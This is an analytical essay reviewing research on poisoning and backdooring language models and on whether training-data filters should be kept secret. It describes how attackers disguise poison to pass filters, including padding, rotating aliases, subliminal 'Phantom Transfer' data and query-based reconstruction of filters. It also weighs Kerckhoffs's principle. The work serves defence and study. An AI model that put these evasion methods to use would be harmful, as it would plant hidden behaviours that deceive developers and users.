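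Zhao and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the scoring rule. This attacker padded each question with ordinary sentences and put the first half or more of the correct answer before the malicious text. The filter still caught every poisoned example in all eight tests. Without the filter, the padded attack worked at least 98% of the time in seven tests and 66% in the other. The disguise therefore weakened the attack little in most cases.

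At one point, Zhao and colleagues conclude that any change that preserves the backdoor also preserves its signature. They later limit this claim to the padding attack and acknowledge that a stronger attacker could search directly for text that keeps the score low while the backdoor still works. Such a search would be difficult because words can't be changed in small steps, but its difficulty for a researcher in 2026 is little guarantee that attackers won't succeed.

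The choice of malicious output may also have helped the filter. In every attack, the poisoned answer ended with an invitation to click a link, which is out of place in an answer to a quiz question. The padding did not change this ending. It is unclear whether GradSentry would detect poison whose answers contain nothing unusual.

### When the trace is the attack's own goal

A developer can also look for traces of poisoning in the model after training. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) audit models fine-tuned on partly poisoned instructions. The poison makes a model insert chosen content, such as a particular name, whenever it does one kind of task, without needing a special trigger.

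The audit compares the fine-tuned model with the original model. It first finds the three tasks, out of 141, on which the two models' next-word predictions differ most. It then samples answers to those tasks and searches for a phrase that recurs in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers and never appears in the original model's. Sun and colleagues call an attack successful if the planted content appears in at least 60% of answers to the target task. Of 53 successful attacks in the main test, the audit identified the right task in 45. It flagged one of 30 clean models.

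An attacker who knows that the audit counts repeated phrases can express the content in several ways that share no words. Sun and colleagues trained 12 models on such poison. For half of the models, the attacker also surrounded the content with phrases that ordinary models often use. All 12 attacks became weaker, with a median drop of 56 percentage points. Ten ended below the 60% bar, and the audit caught the other two.

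This does not prove that evasion destroys the attack. Sun and colleagues warn that the absence of evasions does not show that the audit resists this attacker, because so few attacks still worked well enough to test it. Four of the 12 also started from versions already below the bar. The attacker didn't know the audit's final rules, and the content was all names, which have few natural paraphrases.

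A less informed attacker, who rotated the content through five aliases, had done better in an earlier experiment. Of the three models that Sun and colleagues trained, two still produced one of the aliases in at least 60% of answers. One of those two escaped the audit, and its most frequent phrase had fallen from 92% of answers to 42%.

These results make sense given what the attacker wants. If the goal is to make a model repeat one exact phrase, the audit measures almost the same thing as the attack's success, so the attacker can't reduce the trace without weakening the attack. But if any of five names will do, the attacker can split the trace among them, leaving each with a fifth, and still count any of the five as a success.

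### Poison made of ordinary answers

*Phantom Transfer* is the hardest case for the argument. It builds on subliminal learning, an effect reported in 2025 in which a model trained on another model's output can pick up a trait even when the output is unrelated to it. In one experiment, training on strings of numbers generated by another model gave a model a preference for owls. The effect nearly vanished when the two models came from different families, which made it impractical for attacking a developer whose model the attacker doesn't know.

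Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, removed that limitation. They had a "teacher" model answer the everyday requests in Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions, and told it to be brief and to feel warmly about a chosen subject: Catholicism, Stalin, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. They then discarded every answer in which a list of search patterns or a language-model judge found any hint of the subject. This left short answers, such as a temperature conversion or a one-line definition of a technical term.

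Other models trained on these answers came to favour the subject. Draganov and colleagues measured this by asking each model 50 variants of a question about its favourite thing of the relevant kind and counting how often it named the subject. Models trained on a neutral teacher's answers almost never named it. The attack worked with most combinations of teacher, student and subject, including those where the teacher and student came from different companies.

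The team first showed that their filters could catch other attacks. A word-frequency filter and a language-model judge each removed all the poison from an ordinary backdoor attack that inserts an odd word. A judge given a description of the attack also caught two subtler kinds of poison: a dataset about dishes from one country, which the word filter missed completely, and ordinary-looking answers that encoded hidden information.

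Every filter caught less than 6% of the Phantom Transfer poison, whatever the subject. This was true even of a judge that was told the subject, the method and which model wrote the answers, and was given examples. The basic versions of the two filters removed 3.6% and 7.8% of clean short answers, so they barely distinguished poison from clean data.

The table shows how often GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, named the subject after training on the filtered data. The first results column is for a control in which the team removed a random tenth of the data.

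| Subject | Random removal | Fully informed judge | Every answer paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

Draganov and colleagues describe the reductions as marginal, which is fair for the judge but not for paraphrasing. On average over the four subjects, paraphrasing lowered the rate of biased answers from 57% to 39% for GPT-4.1 and from 60% to 33% for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. An attack that still biases a third of answers is successful, but paraphrasing weakened it more than any attempt to pick out the bad examples did.

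The judge failed partly because of the experiment's design. The attackers had screened their data with GPT-5.1-mini, the same model the defenders used as a judge, so the defenders saw only data that the model had already accepted. A different judge might have found more of the poison, but probably not much more, since four filters that rely on numerical representations of the text, including SPECTRE and spectral signatures, also failed to stop the attack.

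### What Phantom Transfer costs the attacker

Draganov and colleagues trained a small classifier on real examples of the poison to tell clean answers and the four kinds of poison apart. It was right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. That is too weak to filter by, and removing every answer it labeled as poisoned stopped only one of the four attacks. But the classifier's accuracy suggests that each poisoned answer contains a faint signal and that training adds up thousands of these signals, as in the calculation with a = 0.1.

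If so, the attacker should need a lot of poison, and in the experiments they did. The datasets in the main tests were entirely poisoned. When the team mixed in clean data, the attack's strength depended on the share of examples that were poisoned, not on their number: 2,000 in a set of 5,000 were about as potent as 4,000 in a set of 10,000. Souly and colleagues found the reverse for their gibberish backdoor. A developer can therefore weaken Phantom Transfer by adding clean data from elsewhere, which would do little against the gibberish backdoor.

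The kind of request mattered too. Training on 5,000 answers to open-ended requests, such as writing a story, made a model name the subject more than half the time. With answers to moderately open requests, the rate stayed below 20%. Open-ended answers presumably give the teacher more chances to express its attitude through word choice. In a backdoor version, half the training data was poisoned, and the model showed its bias only when the prompt mentioned a particular politician. This version also got past the judge and the paraphrasing.

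These experiments provide no evidence that the attacker would have done better by being more obvious. In a related test, Draganov and colleagues pushed a teacher's internal activations towards a favourable attitude to the subject, and the resulting text praised it openly. Most models trained on that text named the subject less than 20% of the time. They call the result confusing, and the two methods differ in other ways, but it counts against the idea that more obvious poison has more influence.

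The results come only from fine-tuning on short answers. The team did not test reinforcement learning or other goals, such as making the model write worse code, nor did it formally check whether people could spot the poison. Nobody has shown that the effect could survive in web pretraining data, where no poisoner could supply close to 40% of the text.

The influence may also be easier to find in the trained model than in the data. When the team asked the models about their preferences, a second model judged that something was wrong in every test of the ordinary attack, compared with 30% of tests of a clean model. The same questions were much less effective at detecting the backdoor version.

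### Training data that never shows the target behaviour

In Phantom Transfer, the subject is missing from the data because the attackers filtered it out. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) gets a similar result by using gradients to craft training text that makes a model give a secret response to a secret prompt. Neither the prompt nor the response appears in the training data. The method worked on language models pretrained from scratch, with less than 0.005% of the tokens poisoned and no loss on benchmarks.

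Bouaziz and colleagues present this as a way for the owner of a dataset to prove that someone trained on it, and the statistical evidence is extremely strong (a p-value below 10⁻⁵⁵). A poisoner could use the same idea. A filter that searches for the harmful behaviour would find nothing, but one that tests for improbable wording might still catch the poison, because text produced by numerical optimisation can look strange. The share of poison is tiny compared with Phantom Transfer's, which seems to contradict the idea that hidden influence requires a large volume, although learning one secret string is a much simpler change than a general shift in attitude.

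Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, study an attacker who has hardly anything to hide. Some developers fine-tune models on conversations that users contribute, and the attacker is a contributor who wants the finished model to reveal other contributors' questions. The attacker submits ordinary questions with answers, plus exchanges in which someone asks for a question on a given topic and gets one. These exchanges teach the model to produce questions on request, and it then produces other people's as well.

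Furukawa and Oprea added 100 poisoned examples to 5,040 ordinary ones. For one 14-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics problems, the share of other people's questions that the attacker could recover almost word for word rose from 2.4% to 8.4%. When the attacker could only chat with the developer's model, which wrote all the replies, the share was 3.5%.

The filters did poorly, even though the attacker had not tuned the poison to evade them. The best filter, an anomaly detector that used only the responses, found 39% of the poison, and 37% of what it flagged was poisoned. A language-model judge found 4% of the poison. Only 1.7% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, slightly less than the 1.9% expected from flagging examples at random.

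Furukawa and Oprea tested the filters on a single dataset, and none of them was designed to find this attack. The poison's requests for questions follow a common template, so a filter that looks for recurring phrases, as TraceGuard does, might find it. The attacker could respond by varying the template, but nobody has measured how much that would weaken the attack.

### Which attacks pay for evasion

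How much evading a filter weakens an attack seems to depend mostly on how specific the attacker's goal is. An attack that needs one exact thing, such as a rare trigger, a fixed phrase or a particular link, has to repeat it in the data or in the model's answers. Varying it weakens what the model learns, as most of Sun and colleagues' attackers found, and paraphrasing usually destroys it, as Graf and colleagues showed with random characters and artificial triggers. For these attacks, the defender's argument is roughly right. Even so, the aliases and the reworded Text-Guided Backdoor show that a little variety can sometimes get an attack past a filter without ruining it.

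An attack loses almost no strength by passing the filter when the text that carries its lesson is acceptable in its own right, because it doesn't need a disguise. This is true of the requests for questions that Furukawa and Oprea studied, and probably also of plain claims that one brand is better than another and of the prose poison of Hu and colleagues. A filter that was stricter about odd text would not make these attacks any weaker.

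Phantom Transfer requires a large volume of poisoned data. Someone who can plant only a few hundred pages on the web can't supply enough, but a company that sells fine-tuning data or a volunteer who uploads a popular instruction set could, since either might provide most of what a developer trains on. For that developer, the share of the data that comes from any one supplier may be a better guide to the risk than the filter's recall.

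## What an attacker can learn about a secret filter

Many of the attackers described so far knew exactly which filter they faced. A developer can withhold details of its filter, and companies that sell access to closed models usually withhold most of them. How much this hinders a poisoner depends on which details stay hidden and how well the poisoner can guess them.

| What a developer can hide | What a poisoner gains by knowing it | Who usually discloses it |
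|---|---|---|
| That a filter exists | A reason to disguise the poison | Nearly everyone |
| Its type | A guide to which public filter resembles it | Open projects, and some closed developers in outline |
| Its training data | The means to train a close copy | Some open projects |
| Its weights | The exact score of any draft | Some open projects |
| Its threshold | The score a draft has to reach | Most open projects |
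| Random choices made in a run | Which documents chance will favour | Nobody in advance |

The builders of DCLM and FineWeb-Edu published everything in the table except the last item. FineWeb's deduplication kept one random document from each group of near-copies, and nobody could have known which one before the program ran. Closed filters are rarely completely secret. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz list Llama 3 among the models whose developers used a quality classifier, so the existence and general type of Meta's filter are public.

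Some of these facts are of little use alone. A poisoner who has the filter's weights but not its threshold can rank drafts and still not know which will pass, and a threshold is useless without the scores it applies to. To make up for missing facts, a poisoner can practise on a similar filter, send test items to the real one, or study data and models that the real one helped to produce.

### Practising on a stand-in

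A surrogate filter is one that an attacker builds or downloads to imitate a filter they cannot see. An attack "transfers" if poison that works on the surrogate also works on the real filter. Transfer is plausible because classifiers trained on similar data tend to rely on similar cues.

In *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) measured how much different limits on an attacker's knowledge and control weaken an attack. FAIL stands for features, algorithm, instances (the training examples) and leverage (the features an attacker can change). Their attackers planted innocent-looking examples to make a model misjudge one chosen item, for instance to let a particular malicious Android app through. The attackers designed the poison on their own copy of the model, and the team then tested it on the real one.

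| What the attacker did not fully know | Success against malware detector | Success against image classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing hidden | 50% | 70% |
| Algorithm or its settings | 33–35% | 65–67% |
| Training examples | 21–29% | 62–69% |
| Features | 3–12% | 63–71% |

Hiding features protected the malware detector well, although secrecy barely helped the image classifier. Hiding the features also misled the attackers. When they knew a fifth of the detector's features, their poison worked 79% of the time on their own copy but only 3% of the time on the real detector.

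These figures are for poison that changes a trained model, whereas getting past a filter is evasion. Suciu and colleagues also tested an existing evasion method on pictures of handwritten digits, and it transferred much less well. It worked 80% of the time with full knowledge and at most 20% when the features, the algorithm or part of the training data was hidden. Earlier work had reported success above 80% without full knowledge, probably because those attackers trained their surrogates on data that gave a closer copy of the target.

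The study also included something close to a secret filter. In the malware experiment, each poisoned app needed a "harmless" label from VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products. Suciu and colleagues built 11,847 poisoned apps from apps that VirusTotal still labeled harmless, and 89% of them kept that label. But these were harmless apps with about ten added features, such as permissions, so the antivirus products had little to detect.

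Web poisoners can read the text they write, so a text filter's hidden features would have to come from outside the text, for example from a site's history or from whether a passage was missing from the previous crawl. The malware result suggests that hidden features like these would be harder to work around than secret weights on the words. Nobody has tested this on text filters.

More recent evidence confirms that the choice of surrogate matters. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025) ran nine evasion attacks on 181 image classifiers. Some were "defended", meaning their developers had trained or modified them to resist such attacks. The table shows the average error on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs.

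| Target | No attack | Attack built on ordinary model | Attack built on defended model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 6.0% | 77.4% | 26.8% |
| Defended model | 12.3% | 14.8% | 21.3% |

An attacker did better with a surrogate of the same kind as the target. The choice of defended model mattered much less, so an attacker who knew only the target's general type could get most of the benefit.

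Fenaux and colleagues treated the contest between attacker and developer as a game in which each side chooses an ordinary or a defended model. The developer lost surprisingly little by disclosing its choice. Disclosure helped the attacker in 11 of 18 combinations of attack and dataset, but it never raised the error by more than 1.04 percentage points. A sensible developer would defend the model most of the time anyway, as a sensible attacker would assume. By the same reasoning, a developer gains little by hiding that it uses a quality classifier.

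An attacker who practices on the wrong surrogate for a secret filter can do worse than one who makes random changes. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (Košťál and Jureček, 2026) reviews AMG, a program that learned to alter malware so that one public classifier would accept it. AMG succeeded 53.8% of the time against that classifier, 11.4% against another and 2.3% on average against commercial antivirus products. Random alterations succeeded 11.7% of the time against the commercial products, so the training had made AMG less effective against them.

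### Poison made for one data filter and run through another

There is a direct test of whether poison transfers between training-data filters, but only for fine-tuning data. In *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) made poison for DataMan, a model that rates text quality, and then tried it on two other quality filters, QuRater and DEITA. To make poison that would weaken a model's refusals, they had a language model rewrite the examples over many rounds, using DataMan's ratings and an estimate of how much harm training on each example would do.

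Even when DataMan kept only the top 10% of the data, more than 90% of the poison rewritten from openly harmful examples survived. Harmful examples that had not been rewritten tended to receive low ratings, so the rewriting helped the poison pass the filter. Models trained on the filtered data averaged between 3.30 and 4.01 on a five-point harmfulness scale. Li and colleagues report that the rewritten poison kept its advantage under the two filters it had not been made for.

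This is good evidence that hiding the choice among similar filters offers limited protection. But these filters all derive their scores from language models' judgments of text, as does the FineWeb-Edu classifier. DCLM's classifier learned instead from examples of good and bad documents. Nobody appears to have tested poison made for one pretraining filter on another.

The indirect evidence about pretraining filters is mixed. Rewriting text in the style of Wikipedia raised average scores on three public classifiers, even though the rewriting model had no access to them. But all three use the same embedding model, so they are hardly independent tests. High scores did not carry over between classifiers for the exam questions that Godey and colleagues planted, which the DCLM classifier strongly favoured and the team's own classifier did not.

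Complete pipelines can differ even more. Zhang and colleagues recreated the page format of a blogger's tarpit, filled it with generated text, and changed one formatting feature at a time. The table shows the share of pages that each public pipeline kept.

| Change to the page | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 49.2% | 0.0% |
| Shorter paragraphs | 0.3% | 17.9% | 4.4% |
| More symbols | 0.0% | 49.2% | 0.0% |
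| Sixty links instead of five | 91.9% | 28.6% | 0.0% |

The format that passed FineWeb's pipeline most often never passed DCLM's. With shorter paragraphs, a few pages passed DCLM's pipeline but almost none passed FineWeb's. A poisoner who guessed the wrong pipeline could have nearly all their pages filtered out, though one with enough pages could post several versions and accept that most would fail.

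Attackers don't need a surrogate for some kinds of poison, because these are inconspicuous by most measures. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) describes attackers who knew the training data and the model but not the defence. Their poison, designed to be hard to detect in general, got past several existing defences, and in some cases the defended model did worse than an undefended one. The Phantom Transfer poison of Draganov and colleagues survived all 11 defences they tried, so keeping the choice of defence secret would not have helped.

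However, poison that is not designed to evade filters can be easy to catch. Bouaziz and colleagues did not try to disguise the text they crafted for *Winter Soldier*, and a public quality classifier from Nvidia rated all of it low quality.

### Reconstructing a filter from its answers

An attacker who can submit items to the real filter and see its decisions may not need a surrogate. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, worked out how many queries an attacker needs. Their attacker starts with one item the filter accepts and one it rejects, and tries to find the accepted item closest to an ideal message, such as the most persuasive version of a spam email.

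They mostly studied linear classifiers, which multiply each feature of an item by a weight and add up the results. The filter rejects item x if

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > T,

where the w's are the weights and T is the threshold. If the features are quantities that an attacker can vary smoothly, the reconstruction works as follows:

1. Change the rejected item's features one at a time to match the accepted item. At some point the decision flips, which shows that the last feature changed has a weight other than zero. This takes at most n queries.
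2. Adjust that feature, halving the remaining range each time, until the item is just on the accepted side of the boundary.
3. Vary each of the other features until the decision flips. The size of the change required gives that feature's weight relative to the weight of the feature from step 1.

Halving the possible range of a weight 20 times narrows it about a million-fold, so a filter with 1,000 features would take on the order of 20,000 queries. Lowd and Meek proved that an attacker can estimate every weight to any desired precision, and that the number of queries needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The attacker can then find an item that the filter accepts and that is almost as close as possible to the attacker's ideal.

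A filter that returned scores as well as decisions would be much easier to copy. With n features, n + 1 suitable queries would give enough linear equations to solve for every weight and any constant term.

When each feature is simply whether a word is present, even deciding whether a particular word can ever affect the outcome is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known. But the attacker can succeed without knowing which words matter. Starting from an accepted message, the attacker repeatedly undoes a change, or replaces two changes with one, and keeps the result whenever the filter still accepts it. If all changes count equally, the final message needs at most twice as many changes as the best possible one.

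Lowd and Meek tried this on two spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The attacker did not know the filters' full vocabulary and worked from an ordinary word list.

| Word list | Filter | Median words changed | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 dictionary words | Naive Bayes | 23 | 261,000 |
| 23,000 dictionary words | Maximum entropy | 10 | 119,000 |
| 1,000 common words | Naive Bayes | 34 | 25,000 |
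| 1,000 common words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 random words | Naive Bayes | 31 | 23,000 |
| 1,000 random words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 9,000 |

The naive Bayes and maximum entropy filters are both linear but learn their weights differently. In more than half of the runs, the attacker's message had at most 17% more changes than the minimum possible. This figure excludes the 16% of naive Bayes runs and 28% of maximum entropy runs in which the attacker never found a word that flipped the decision. But Lowd and Meek chose a method that was easy to analyse, and expected that an attacker who knew about spam could manage with far fewer queries.

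*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the result to any classifier whose accepted or rejected region is convex. The attacker also finds a nearly optimal item in polynomially many queries, without reconstructing the boundary. The guarantee doesn't cover large neural networks because neither region is generally convex. A fastText filter like DCLM's, which averages over words, is much closer to the linear case.

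### What released data and models give away

A web poisoner usually cannot query a pretraining filter, but can learn about it from a published dataset that was filtered with it. If a developer builds the dataset from Common Crawl, the poisoner can compare it with the raw archive. Pages in both are examples of what the filters accept. Pages missing from the dataset are noisier evidence of what they reject, because extraction or deduplication may have removed them. Even so, the poisoner gets millions of labelled examples for training a surrogate filter without posting anything.

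*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies people who learn a secret rule from other people's results. Its main example is lending, where applicants share information about who got a loan. In Germany, a campaign collected people's data to reconstruct the secret formula of SCHUFA, a credit-scoring company.

Ghalme and colleagues show that a small error in the estimated rule can affect many people. Applicants change their details just enough to pass the rule they have inferred, so they cluster near its threshold, where it is most likely to differ from the real rule. Suppose the two rules give different results for only 2% of applicants before anyone changes their details. If a further 20% change theirs and end up where the rules differ, the lender may reject them all. A poisoner who aims for the lowest score that seems sufficient runs the same risk.

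An attacker will find it harder to learn what happened to their own poison than to learn from other people's pages. Zhang and colleagues looked for pages from Nepenthes, a public tarpit, in two of the crawls that went into FineWeb. Common Crawl had archived 36 of these pages, and the researchers searched more than 443 million FineWeb documents to find the one that had survived. Its timestamp matched the archived copy's to the second. Poison Fountain's output would be harder to trace this way because it generates new text for every request. This helps the output survive deduplication, but the operator has no fixed text to look for unless they keep copies of what they serve.

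A technical paper may describe how a filter was trained in enough detail for someone to build a similar one. A finished model gives weaker evidence about its filter. If the model reproduces a distinctive passage, that passage or a copy of it was probably in the training data, but if it can't, the filter may still have accepted the text. For closed models, even the steps before filtering are hidden. Zhang and colleagues note that commercial crawlers don't publish what they fetch or store.

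### Fast answers and slow ones

A feedback channel is any way for an attacker to learn whether its content was accepted. The delays below are rough.

| Channel | Delay | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| Public filter run in private | Seconds | The exact score of a draft |
| Service that accepts or rejects an uploaded dataset | Seconds to hours | A decision, perhaps without reasons |
| Published training corpus | Months | Which documents got in, but not why others didn't |
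| Open model with unpublished data | Months or longer | That a few memorised passages probably got in |
| Closed pretraining run | Possibly never | Often nothing |

Whether Lowd and Meek's method is practical depends on how quickly the attacker gets answers. At one query a minute, 9,000 queries would take about six days and 261,000 about six months. If the attacker could see the filter's decisions only in a corpus published twice a year, 9,000 queries sent one at a time would take 4,500 years. Posting thousands of test pages at once would not speed up most of the method's steps, because each depends on the answer to the previous query. The developer might also have replaced the filter by the time the answers arrived.

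How much an attacker learns from a rejection also depends on how many bad examples it takes to trigger one. Suppose a fine-tuning service rejects a dataset of 1,000 examples because of a single bad one, without saying which. The attacker can upload half of the dataset, see whether the service accepts it, and keep halving the part that contains the problem. Ten uploads are enough to find the example. If the service rejected only datasets with many bad examples, the attacker would learn less from each upload. Limits on uploads would slow the search in either case.

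Malware authors can use services to test a file before releasing it, but a poisoner facing a closed pretraining filter has no equivalent. A pretraining filter is therefore likely to stay secret longer than one used by a fine-tuning service that responds to every upload.

### What an uncertain threshold costs

A poisoner who can't find the exact threshold can aim well above their best estimate. Suppose the poisoner can score drafts correctly on FineWeb-Edu's scale and has estimated a single secret threshold from accepted and rejected pages. If the error in the estimate is normally distributed with an illustrative standard deviation of 0.25 points, a draft that scores d points above the estimate passes with probability Φ(d / 0.25), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

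| Desired chance of passing | Points above the estimate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 90% | 0.32 |
| 99% | 0.58 |
| 99.9% | 0.77 |

To be 90% sure of passing, the poisoner has to aim 0.32 points above the estimated cutoff. Wikipedia-style rewriting alone raised the FineWeb-Edu classifier's mean score by 0.30 points. A draft that started at the estimated cutoff and gained 0.30 points would have an 88% chance of passing. But that gain is an average over ordinary web pages, and a draft that already scored well might gain less.

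The 90% is the chance that the poisoner's target score is high enough to pass the filter, not the share of documents that will pass. If every draft has the same score, they all pass or all fail, so posting more copies doesn't raise that chance. The poisoner could instead spread the drafts over a range of scores.

Posting more pages helps if the poisoner is uncertain about individual scores, for example because they rely on an imperfect surrogate of the filter whose errors vary independently from page to page. Pages aimed exactly at the threshold would then pass about half the time, and the poisoner could make up for the failures by posting twice as many.

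Getting pages past the filter becomes much harder when the poisoner knows less about its threshold. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 2 and 4, a page needs a score of 3.8 to have a 90% chance of passing. Rewriting alone would raise few ordinary pages to that score, since it got only about 1% of them past a threshold of 4 in the Wikipedia-style study. A poisoner who wrote pages from scratch could choose a subject that scores well, if it suited the attack.

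## The arguments for publishing filters and for keeping them secret

Keeping a filter secret hinders poisoners, but it also hurts the developer, because outsiders cannot examine the filter for faults. People who favour publication often appeal to Kerckhoffs's principle, a nineteenth-century rule that a cryptographic system should remain secure even if everything about it except the key is public. However, filters have nothing quite like a key.

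### What Kerckhoffs asked for

In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris, listed six requirements for a cipher that an army could use for years. The second is that the system must not depend on secrecy, so that it can fall into enemy hands without harm. The third concerns the key, the short piece of information that sets the cipher for a particular group of correspondents. They must be able to remember it without notes and change it whenever they like.

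Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" to mean hiding the code books, tables and machines, not the key. An army has to give these materials to many officers, and the enemy may capture a copy in any battle, even if every officer is loyal. He thought this risk was reason enough to give up the French army's code dictionary. He also rejected an Austrian colonel's cipher, mainly because it required secrecy, even though it seemed unbreakable to him.

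*Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) states the modern version of the principle, which is that security must depend only on the choice of keys and designers should treat everything else as public knowledge. This is advice about design and does not oblige anyone to publish. A developer could build a filter that would still work if poisoners knew all about it, and still keep it secret. Kerckhoffs himself went further and wanted a method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy, because officers who had learned to break ciphers would avoid the mistakes that reveal keys.

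Applied to training data, the argument is that poisoners will eventually learn how a filter works. A filter that depends on their ignorance will then fail, perhaps without the developer noticing. Developers should therefore rely only on filters that still work when poisoners understand them, and publishing such a filter gives poisoners little help.

Developers may not have any filters that remain effective once poisoners know how they work. Cryptographers have ciphers that have withstood decades of attack by people who know the design. Nobody has shown the same for a training-data filter, and informed attackers have got past several poison detectors. If every available filter gets weaker once poisoners know it, a developer loses something by publishing. A follower of Kerckhoffs could reply that the developer should still measure recall against an informed attacker and treat any benefit from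 secrecy as a bonus. That seems right, but it doesn't give the developer a reason to publish.

### Why a filter has no key

Petitcolas reads the second and third requirements together to mean that any secret is a possible point of failure, so a system should have few secrets and make them easy to replace. Gantmann and Akhawe write in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, their introduction to a reprinted English translation, that people often forget the part about replacement.

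Like a cipher key, a filter's threshold is a single number that a developer can change quickly, but it has few plausible values. If a poisoner knows that the threshold is between 2 and 4 on FineWeb-Edu's scale and tries steps of 0.1, there are only 21 possibilities, compared with about 3.4 × 10³⁸ for a modern 128-bit key. A cipher key that is slightly wrong usually produces nonsense, but the poisoner doesn't need the exact threshold, because a page that scores 4 passes at every threshold in the range.

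A developer could keep the classifier's many weights secret and replace them, but the new version may make similar decisions, so an attack built on a surrogate filter could still work against it. Replacing the weights also means running the classifier over all the documents again, which is expensive. Secret random draws during filtering are more like a cryptographic key, because a developer can make new ones for every run.

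The case for secrecy is stronger for filters than for ciphers, because filters usually have no equivalent of a cryptographic key. Cryptographers can publish a cipher's design and keep only the key secret, but a developer who publishes a filter's design, weights and threshold has usually kept nothing secret.

### What outsiders find

One reason to publish that doesn't depend on the analogy with ciphers is that outsiders find faults the builders missed. Godey and colleagues discovered that the DCLM classifier favours exam questions, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz showed that a change of style can get a page accepted, and Zhang and colleagues measured how much faulty text passes. They all used public classifiers, which they could study without a developer's permission. Private filters may well have the same faults.

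Poisoners can read those papers too. *ATLAS* (2020), a regularly updated catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the American non-profit MITRE, lists searching published research for known vulnerabilities as an attack technique. Kerckhoffs expected a similar complaint about his own work, that it exposed weaknesses foreign enemies might exploit. He denied that this made him a bad citizen, since the army could not fix weaknesses it did not know about.

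His defence assumes that somebody will fix the weakness. A developer can retrain a public classifier, but other developers go on using datasets filtered with the old one. Whether publishing a fault does more good than harm therefore depends on how quickly developers act on it, and there is little evidence about that.

Researchers also need filters to be published. DCLM showed that the choice of filter can noticeably change a model's benchmark scores. If two laboratories compare training methods but use different secret filters, they could easily mistake an effect of the filter for an effect of the method.

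A developer could instead publish the filtered dataset and keep the classifier secret. Other people could then repeat the training run and search the data for poison, but they could not apply the same filter to new data. Poisoners could train a surrogate classifier on the dataset, so withholding the original would protect less than it seems to.

The remaining argument for publishing is that secrets get out anyway. Employees change jobs, and technical papers reveal details. If each person who knows a filter independently has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 10% with ten such people and 63% with a hundred. Kerckhoffs had the same worry about code books. But a leak helps poisoners only while the developer still uses the filter, and after three years the leaked filter may be obsolete.

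### What secrecy takes from a poisoner

Defenders of secrecy can argue that even imperfect secrecy adds work for the poisoner, and that small additions add up when an attack needs hundreds of accepted documents. Without a public filter to test drafts on, a poisoner may have to post many pages that fail for each one that passes. That is a serious burden for someone who has to build a credible website for each page, but not for someone with software that posts automatically.

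If a filter is secret, a poisoner also cannot test drafts against it, and so does not know how many pages, if any, got in or when to stop. If the finished model shows no sign of the planted behaviour, the poisoner cannot tell whether the filter removed the poison or the model did not learn from it, and these two problems call for different changes.

How much secrecy hinders a poisoner depends on how they get text into the training data. Feedback from an open pipeline didn't significantly help Graf and colleagues' simulated commenter, so keeping the pipeline secret would have done little to hinder that attacker. It would probably do more to hinder someone who controls whole pages.

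A developer that keeps its filter secret may also overestimate how well it works and invest less in other defences. Recall measured on old attacks will look just as good for a secret filter as for a public one, but outsiders cannot correct the figure if the filter is secret. The developer can still avoid this mistake by hiring people to attack the filter with full knowledge of it, but it loses the outsiders who would have done so without being asked.

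### How secrecy can hurt the people who keep it

Ghalme and colleagues proved that hiding a rule can hurt whoever applies it, even if they don't mind the loss of outside scrutiny. This can happen, for example, when loan applicants can change their details, with some effort or expense, to look better.

Let h(x) be the correct decision about applicant x, f the lender's actual rule, and f̂ the applicants' guess at that rule. If applicants try to satisfy f̂, let x̂ be what x's details look like after the changes. The strategic error is the lender's error rate after everyone has made their changes:

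err(f, f̂) = probability that h(x) ≠ f(x̂).

If the lender publishes the rule, applicants respond to f itself and the error is err(f, f). The price of opacity is the difference:

price of opacity = err(f, f̂) − err(f, f).

A positive price means that secrecy makes the lender's decisions worse. For example, suppose applicants deserve a loan if their true score is at least 60, and every applicant can raise their apparent score by up to 10 points. The lender knows this and sets the bar at 70. If the bar is public, everyone with a true score from 60 to 69 raises their apparent score to 70 and gets a loan. Nobody with a true score below 60 can reach the bar, so the lender makes no mistakes.

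Now suppose that the bar is secret and 20% of applicants have true scores from 60 to 69, spread evenly.

| Applicants' guess at the bar | What qualified applicants below 70 do | Price of opacity |
|---|---|---|
| 68 | Raise their score only to 68, or leave it alone, and fail | 20 points |
| 70 | Raise their score to 70 and pass | 0 |
| 72 | Raise their score to 72 and pass, except those at 60 and 61, who give up | 4 points |

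Guessing slightly below a filter's threshold is much worse than guessing slightly above it, because everyone who relies on the low guess stops just short of the threshold.

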